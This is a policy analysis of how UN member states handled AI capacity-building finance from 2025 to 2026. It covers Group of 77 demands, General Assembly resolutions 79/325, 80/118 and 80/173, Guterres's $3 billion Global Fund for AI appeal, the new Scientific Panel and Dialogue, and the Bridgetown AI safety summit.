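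A month later, the Group of 77 made more detailed proposals. It wanted a Panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which governments sit in the plenary and elect the leadership. It also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies on gaps in knowledge, particularly for developing countries, and suggested a dedicated UN office that could ensure "systematic capacity-building". Both the studies and the office would have needed funding, but the group named no source. Neither idea was adopted, and the Panel instead synthesises existing research with support from existing staff.

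The bloc's bargaining power was greatest in June. Global Partners Digital reported that the bloc had told other delegations it could not support revision 2 and had called for arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies, laws and regulations. Revision 3 came out a week after that report, with a longer capacity clause and a new paragraph on UN agencies. The timing suggests that the co-facilitators made these changes to win the bloc over. They kept the limit to existing resources, which governments worried about UN spending would have wanted. Revision 3 gave developing countries a broader description of the problem without requiring anyone to pay more.

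Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77, and *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025) reported the outcome as a major diplomatic win for the country. The group was more guarded at the adoption, saying that its flexibility in the talks should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, the first of which was capacity-building.

The best public indication of what the Group of 77 and China requested in writing comes from a speech on 26 August by Iran, a member of the group. Iran complained that governments had largely disregarded the priorities in the group's letter, and it named four: a plenary through which governments could engage with the Panel, a central role for governments in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for participants from developing countries. Only the fellowships would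 have sent money directly to people from developing countries, and they would have paid for representation, not for AI capacity at home.

Iran's list may be incomplete, since it introduced the four items with the word "particularly". But Iran was the speaker most openly dissatisfied about resources, and if the group had fought for a fund and lost, Iran would likely have said so here. The group probably did not make AI financing a central demand in these negotiations.

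No public record from the negotiations shows what the African Group, the small island states or India wanted on AI financing. None of them spoke on the AI resolution at the United Nations meeting on 26 August. Most of these countries belong to the Group of 77, so its statements are the nearest available guide, but a bloc that includes both China and the world's poorest countries has to leave out whatever its members disagree about. Kenya's role does not show their separate positions either, because it was negotiating for the whole group.

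The financing report's argument for public grants applies to many African and small island states, so their governments would have had a good case to make. Its warning about vulnerable states outside Africa is especially relevant to islands in the Pacific and the Caribbean. The record contains too little to attribute any argument to India.

### China, Russia, Europe and the United States

China supported the Group of 77's statement and added that AI could become "an international public good" that benefits all of humanity. If AI is such a good, the countries that lead in it have a reason to share it, and the UN is a natural place to organise this because every country has a seat there. China also promoted its own plans, including a World AI Cooperation Organization it had proposed in July. It promised "concrete actions" to close the divide between countries but did not announce a sum or mention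 the proposed Global Fund for AI or the cost of the new UN bodies.

Russia said it aimed to build developing countries' capacity through cooperation, technology transfer and staff training. It also called for opposition to "illegitimate unilateral measures" that hold back technological development, by which it presumably meant sanctions and export controls. The argument has some merit, since a grant for computing power is of little use to a country that cannot legally buy the chips. Russia is itself a target of such measures, so it has an obvious interest in opposing them. It did not say who should pay for the training or comment on the UN's costs.

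From the beginning, the European Union mainly wanted a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Denmark, speaking for the bloc, said that the negotiations had been tougher than expected and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text. The EU also presented the two bodies as a form of capacity-building, and this argument has some merit. A small ministry cannot afford to review the research on AI every year, and a trusted public summary would give it much of what a richer government pays its own experts to produce. This benefit depends on the Panel's independence, which is why the EU treated that as the main issue. In the speech, the EU took no position on a fund.

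Of the governments that spoke on the resolution, only the United Kingdom raised the cost of the new bodies. The EU and Japan had expressed concerns about new structures and their costs in an earlier negotiation, the 2024 consultation on the Compact. Those concerns make it plausible that donors favoured revision 2's limit to existing resources, but no published proposal confirms this.

The United States thanked the co-facilitators for bringing the text to consensus but rejected attempts by global bodies to exert undue influence over AI governance. It warned that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes censorship more likely. In its view, countries gain more from rapid innovation and voluntary cooperation than from a UN process. This is a serious argument about regulation, but it does not address the countries that the market does not reach, which were the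 reason for the proposed fund.

The US delegation dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3. It did not object to the capacity clause, which is also in paragraph 4, and it did not mention AI financing or the cost of the new bodies. It also did not ask for a vote, although later that morning it asked for one on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against. The Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote because no government insisted on one, so the adoption does not show that every government supported every paragraph.

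The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, according to its catalogue entry, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One published account wrongly states that the United States sponsored the resolution with 123 co-sponsors, which would be odd given these reservations. The error appears to come from confusion with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, an AI resolution that the United States did lead and that resolution 79/325 recalls in its preamble.

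## What followed in the General Assembly's eightieth session

On 15 December 2025, less than four months after adopting resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/118, on information and communications technologies for sustainable development. In paragraph 17 the Assembly "takes note of" the financing report, and in paragraph 18 it emphasises the importance of more investment in AI capacity-building.

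The narrow scope of resolution 79/325 is therefore the more likely reason it does not address finance. Once governments were considering a text about technology and development, they were willing to mention the report, but did little more.

### Taking note of the financing report

In decision 55/488 of 2001, the Assembly stated that "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. A government that voted for resolution 80/118 can therefore oppose the Global Fund for AI, and the fund's supporters cannot cite paragraph 17 as an endorsement. The paragraph also does not request consultations, a further report or a decision by any date.

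The Assembly describes the report as "developed in line with the request" in the resolution that contains the Compact, and records that the Secretary-General took into account "the recommendation on a Global Fund on AI". A government that accepted this wording would find it hard to argue later that he exceeded his instructions by proposing a fund.

Elsewhere in the same resolution, the Assembly used warmer language and asked more directly for money:

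| Paragraph of resolution 80/118 | Subject | What the Assembly does | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries | Welcomes its work and invites contributions | Governments, international organisations, foundations and companies, voluntarily |
| 10 | Technology Facilitation Mechanism | Repeats a call for support | A voluntary funding model, still to be explored |
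| 16 | Capacity-building in general | Urges others to provide the necessary resources | "The international community" |
| 17 | The financing report | Takes note of it | Nobody |
| 18 | AI capacity-building | Emphasises the importance of more investment | "Particularly" the private sector and philanthropy |

Paragraph 9 shows that governments could have invited voluntary contributions for AI. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Technology Bank is an existing UN body, while the Global Fund for AI is only a proposal. But governments could still have encouraged the Secretary-General to develop the proposal further.

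The word "particularly" in paragraph 18 shifts the emphasis away from governments, though it does not exclude public money. This fits poorly with the financing report, which argues that private investors will not pay for the minimum capacity in the least equipped countries and that public grants have to come first. Philanthropies could provide such grants, but companies would have to act more like donors than investors to do so.

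In the rest of paragraph 18, the Assembly calls for "leveraging existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms", which is close to wording in resolution 79/325. Governments therefore repeated their preference for existing mechanisms after the Secretary-General had told them that none had the necessary scale and mandate, a finding they neither disputed nor acted on.

### Who voted against resolution 80/118

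The catalogue entry for the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025), confirms a vote of 181 in favour, 2 against and 1 abstention. It does not name the two opponents, but they were very probably Argentina and the United States, which both voted against the text in the Second Committee (economic and financial questions) on 26 November. Israel abstained in the committee. The committee's vote was 174 to 2 with 1 abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Three more delegations later said they had meant to vote in favour, which explains part of the increase from 174 to 181.

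Both opponents had explained their general approach the day before, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Economic and Financial Committee*. The United States said it intended to disengage from most of the committee's resolutions that year. It argued that many of them repeated the same disputes, and that the UN could no longer afford to spend resources where they had little or no effect. Argentina said that the UN's central mission was peace and security, and that many of the committee's texts duplicated other work. It also noted that it had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future and the pact's annexes, which include the Global Digital Compact.

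These statements covered many resolutions at once, so they are weak evidence of either government's view of AI financing. Both governments also voted against resolutions on international trade, external debt and the international financial system that week. Argentina's withdrawal from the Compact is the more specific objection, because the request for financing options comes from the Compact.

The votes in favour are just as hard to interpret. Japan, the United Kingdom and all 27 members of the European Union supported the text in committee, as did China, India and Kenya. A fund would need several of these governments as donors, but voting to take note of a report did not commit them to contributing. India did not speak on AI when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, so its vote at least puts on record a position on a text that mentions the financing report.

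### A task force, a map and a fellowship

Two days later, on 17 December, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 by consensus, according to the *WSIS+20 Review* by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The resolution, titled *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), reviews 20 years of work since the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Neither its paragraphs on financial mechanisms nor those on AI mention the Global Fund for AI.

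In paragraph 67, governments invite ITU to set up an internal task force with other UN bodies to assess gaps in the financing of digital development and make "concrete recommendations" for strengthening financial mechanisms for developing countries. The task force has to report in 2027 to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body that reviews follow-up to the summit. Governments also invite the task force to monitor financial commitments for carrying out the resolution.

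This is a stronger follow-up than either resolution 79/325 or resolution 80/118 provides for AI financing, because it has a responsible body, a deadline and a forum where governments will consider the results. The monitoring could be especially useful because nobody has to report on finance under resolution 79/325. A task force that tracked commitments could publish who had promised money and how much.

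However, the task force covers digital development as a whole, including broadband, digital skills and online services. AI falls within its remit because the resolution has paragraphs on AI capacity-building, but governments did not tell the task force to cover it. The task force could reasonably decide that connecting people to the internet is more urgent, since only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries are online. It also consists of UN staff and has to work within existing resources, so governments and donors will not negotiate commitments there.

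Governments call on development partners to help countries with digital infrastructure and services through "existing and new mechanisms", but for AI capacity-building they promise to use existing ones. This does not rule out a new AI fund, but the text better supports requests for money for data centres and networks than requests for money for AI skills.

In paragraph 86, governments call on the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN system's existing AI capacity-building initiatives, identify gaps and address them, partly through a fellowship for government officials and research programmes. The group was to report on this work at the first Dialogue in July 2026.

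CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some governments supported these measures as a way to build more AI capacity, while others feared they would duplicate existing work. It does not name the governments on either side. The objection is stronger against the fellowship than against the map, because UN agencies already run AI training that a new programme could repeat. A map would show where programmes overlap, which both supporters and opponents of a new fund need to know. If it showed, for example, that several agencies offered similar courses and none paid for computing power, the case for a fund would be stronger but narrower.

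The Group of 77 and China had wanted resolution 79/325 to include fellowships for taking part in meetings, but did not get them. The new fellowship is meant to train officials in AI, which is closer to capacity-building in the financing report's sense. Governments gave it no budget and expected UN bodies to draw on their existing capacities.

In the same resolution, governments treated the more established Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on how to run the internet, more generously. They made it permanent, with "appropriate staffing and resources", and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it before the 80th session ended. Although the forum had a 20-year record and broad support, while the Dialogue had not yet held its first full meeting, the invitation shows that governments could request a funding plan with a deadline when they wanted one.

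### The appeal for $3 billion

On 19 February 2026, António Guterres publicly appealed for money for the fund, which had previously been an option in a report. "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," he told an AI summit in New Delhi. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he said the money would build basic capacity in developing countries: skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He did not explain why he chose the upper end of the financing report's range or give a target date for raising the money.

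He described the target as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple. The comparison shows that the sum is small relative to the industry's income, but it gives no company a reason to pay when its competitors do not, which is the main difficulty with voluntary contributions from business.

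Guterres also said he was making the appeal "encouraged by the General Assembly". The resolutions support this only loosely. He could fairly say that the Assembly had asked him for financing options in the Compact and had encouraged investment in AI capacity in resolution 80/118. But it had not encouraged this fund, and neither the Compact nor the three later resolutions mention a $3 billion target. He may simply have meant that the December resolution heartened him, but a potential donor could easily have heard "encouraged" as a mandate. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported the target but not the phrase.

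A Secretary-General can ask for voluntary contributions without a resolution, so the lack of a mandate does not make the appeal improper. The first draft of the Compact would have had him set up a fund under his own authority. An endorsement from the Assembly would still help a finance ministry justify a contribution to its parliament and make the fund less dependent on one official.

Five months later he was still preparing the proposal. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he promised to issue recommendations on the fund soon and asked governments for their backing, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a republished UN News report. This order of events is unusual, since the financing report had already set out the fund's design and the New Delhi speech had set a target. The promise of further recommendations suggests that important questions were still open, perhaps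 including who would run the fund and who would contribute first.

The Assembly did not ask him for these recommendations in any of its resolutions on AI or digital development from August and December 2025, and the UN already counts the Compact's original request as completed. He would therefore be making the recommendations mainly on his own initiative, and governments would not have to consider them unless a government brought the matter to the Assembly.

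Neither the New Delhi speech nor the UN News report from Shanghai names a government, company or foundation that had promised money. Fundraisers often announce a first large donor together with a target, because one commitment makes the next easier to obtain, but Guterres did not do this in New Delhi. In Shanghai he was still asking for support in general terms. Private talks could have been further along than his speeches suggested.

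### The network of national centres

In his New Delhi speech, Guterres gave better news about help in kind, saying that governments had responded to his call for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Global Issues reported that by July, more than 20 of the UN's 193 member states, including China, had nominated centres for the network.

This proposal had advanced further than any other in the financing report. Nominating a centre is much easier than contributing to a fund, because a government can put forward an institute it already pays for and keep control of the institute's budget. The government also gains some international standing.

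The UN News report does not include enough detail to judge the network's value. A centre would help tier 0 countries if it trained their officials at its own expense, but would do little for them if it mainly exchanged research with similar institutes in other well-equipped countries. The report identifies only China as a nominating country, so it is unclear how many of the centres are in countries that need assistance and how many are in countries that could offer it.

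Even a well-resourced network would cover only part of the minimum capacity. Centres can teach skills, share data and help write a national strategy, but officials can do little with their training if their ministry has unreliable electricity and no access to computing power. The network could still make a future fund more effective, because the fund could pay existing centres to train people instead of building new ones.

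### The Panel and the Dialogue begin work

The Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In August 2025 the United States had criticised global AI governance but let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. It was unwilling to do the same in February, even though that vote concerned only the choice of experts.

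The change matters for financing because many of the companies that the Secretary-General hoped would contribute are American. They can donate to a UN fund against their government's wishes, but may prefer not to. Other governments would have to provide more of the core money, and the largest of them are already under pressure to give to existing funds.

In his New Delhi speech a week after the vote, Guterres urged governments, industry and civil society to "contribute to the Panel's work". He did not say whether he meant money, data or expertise, and he did not name any donors. Because resolution 79/325 sets no deadline for publishing contributions, a list of donors could appear long after the money arrives.

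The Panel nevertheless presented a preliminary report on 6 July, less than five months after its appointment, at the opening of the Dialogue in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), the experts warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel produced this first assessment with limited support, but a full yearly summary of research on opportunities, risks and impacts will need more staff time. The preliminary report therefore provides little evidence of whether existing resources are sufficient.

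The two-day Dialogue brought together governments, technology companies, academics, civil society and technical experts. Bridging AI divides was one of its themes. In his opening speech, Guterres named capacity as one of four priorities, alongside safety, human rights and transparency. According to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026), he also called for greater access to AI for the billions of people who cannot use it.

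Xinhua's account of the first day mentions no sum, pledge or proposal for a fund, and gives no figures on participants from the least developed countries or on who paid for their travel. Safety dominated the opening, understandably given the Panel's warning, and that day's reports present capacity as a shared goal without discussing its cost. Eleven days later, in Shanghai, Guterres put expanding capacity in developing countries first among his priorities and spoke about the fund.

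### Bridgetown and the end of Guterres's term

The most specific new idea came from outside the Assembly, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, during the 81st session. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would cooperate to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

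Regional pools have clear advantages for small states, because ten countries with a few dozen AI developers each might keep a large cluster busy when one alone could not. A company could also offer time on machines it already owns, which costs it less than donating cash. In 2024, the Advisory Body wanted a global fund to pay for similar shared computing.

Pools also have recurring costs, because chips need electricity and maintenance and become outdated within a few years. Choosing the host country and deciding who gets computing time can both cause disputes. Xinhua reported no budget, location or number of chips. Computing power is only one part of the minimum capacity, so the pools would complement but could not replace a fund for skills and data.

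The summit's call to action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The call is not binding, and the Assembly had already encouraged the same four groups to support the Panel and the Dialogue. Barbados, a small island state, had a prominent place in the summit's debate. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. No small island state had spoken on AI when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325.

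Guterres's main request in Bridgetown was about safety. He asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Linking safety to investment could help developing countries, which might offer to support such a framework in return for investment. But their leverage is limited, because a framework for the most powerful models depends mainly on the few countries where companies build them. Xinhua's short news report does not mention the Global Fund for AI or the recommendations promised in Shanghai, but it could easily have left them out.

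Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The second Dialogue, the review of the Compact and the ITU task force's 2027 report will still be required after he leaves, because governments wrote all three into resolutions. The $3 billion target is not in a resolution, so his successor could adopt, reduce or drop it without asking the Assembly.
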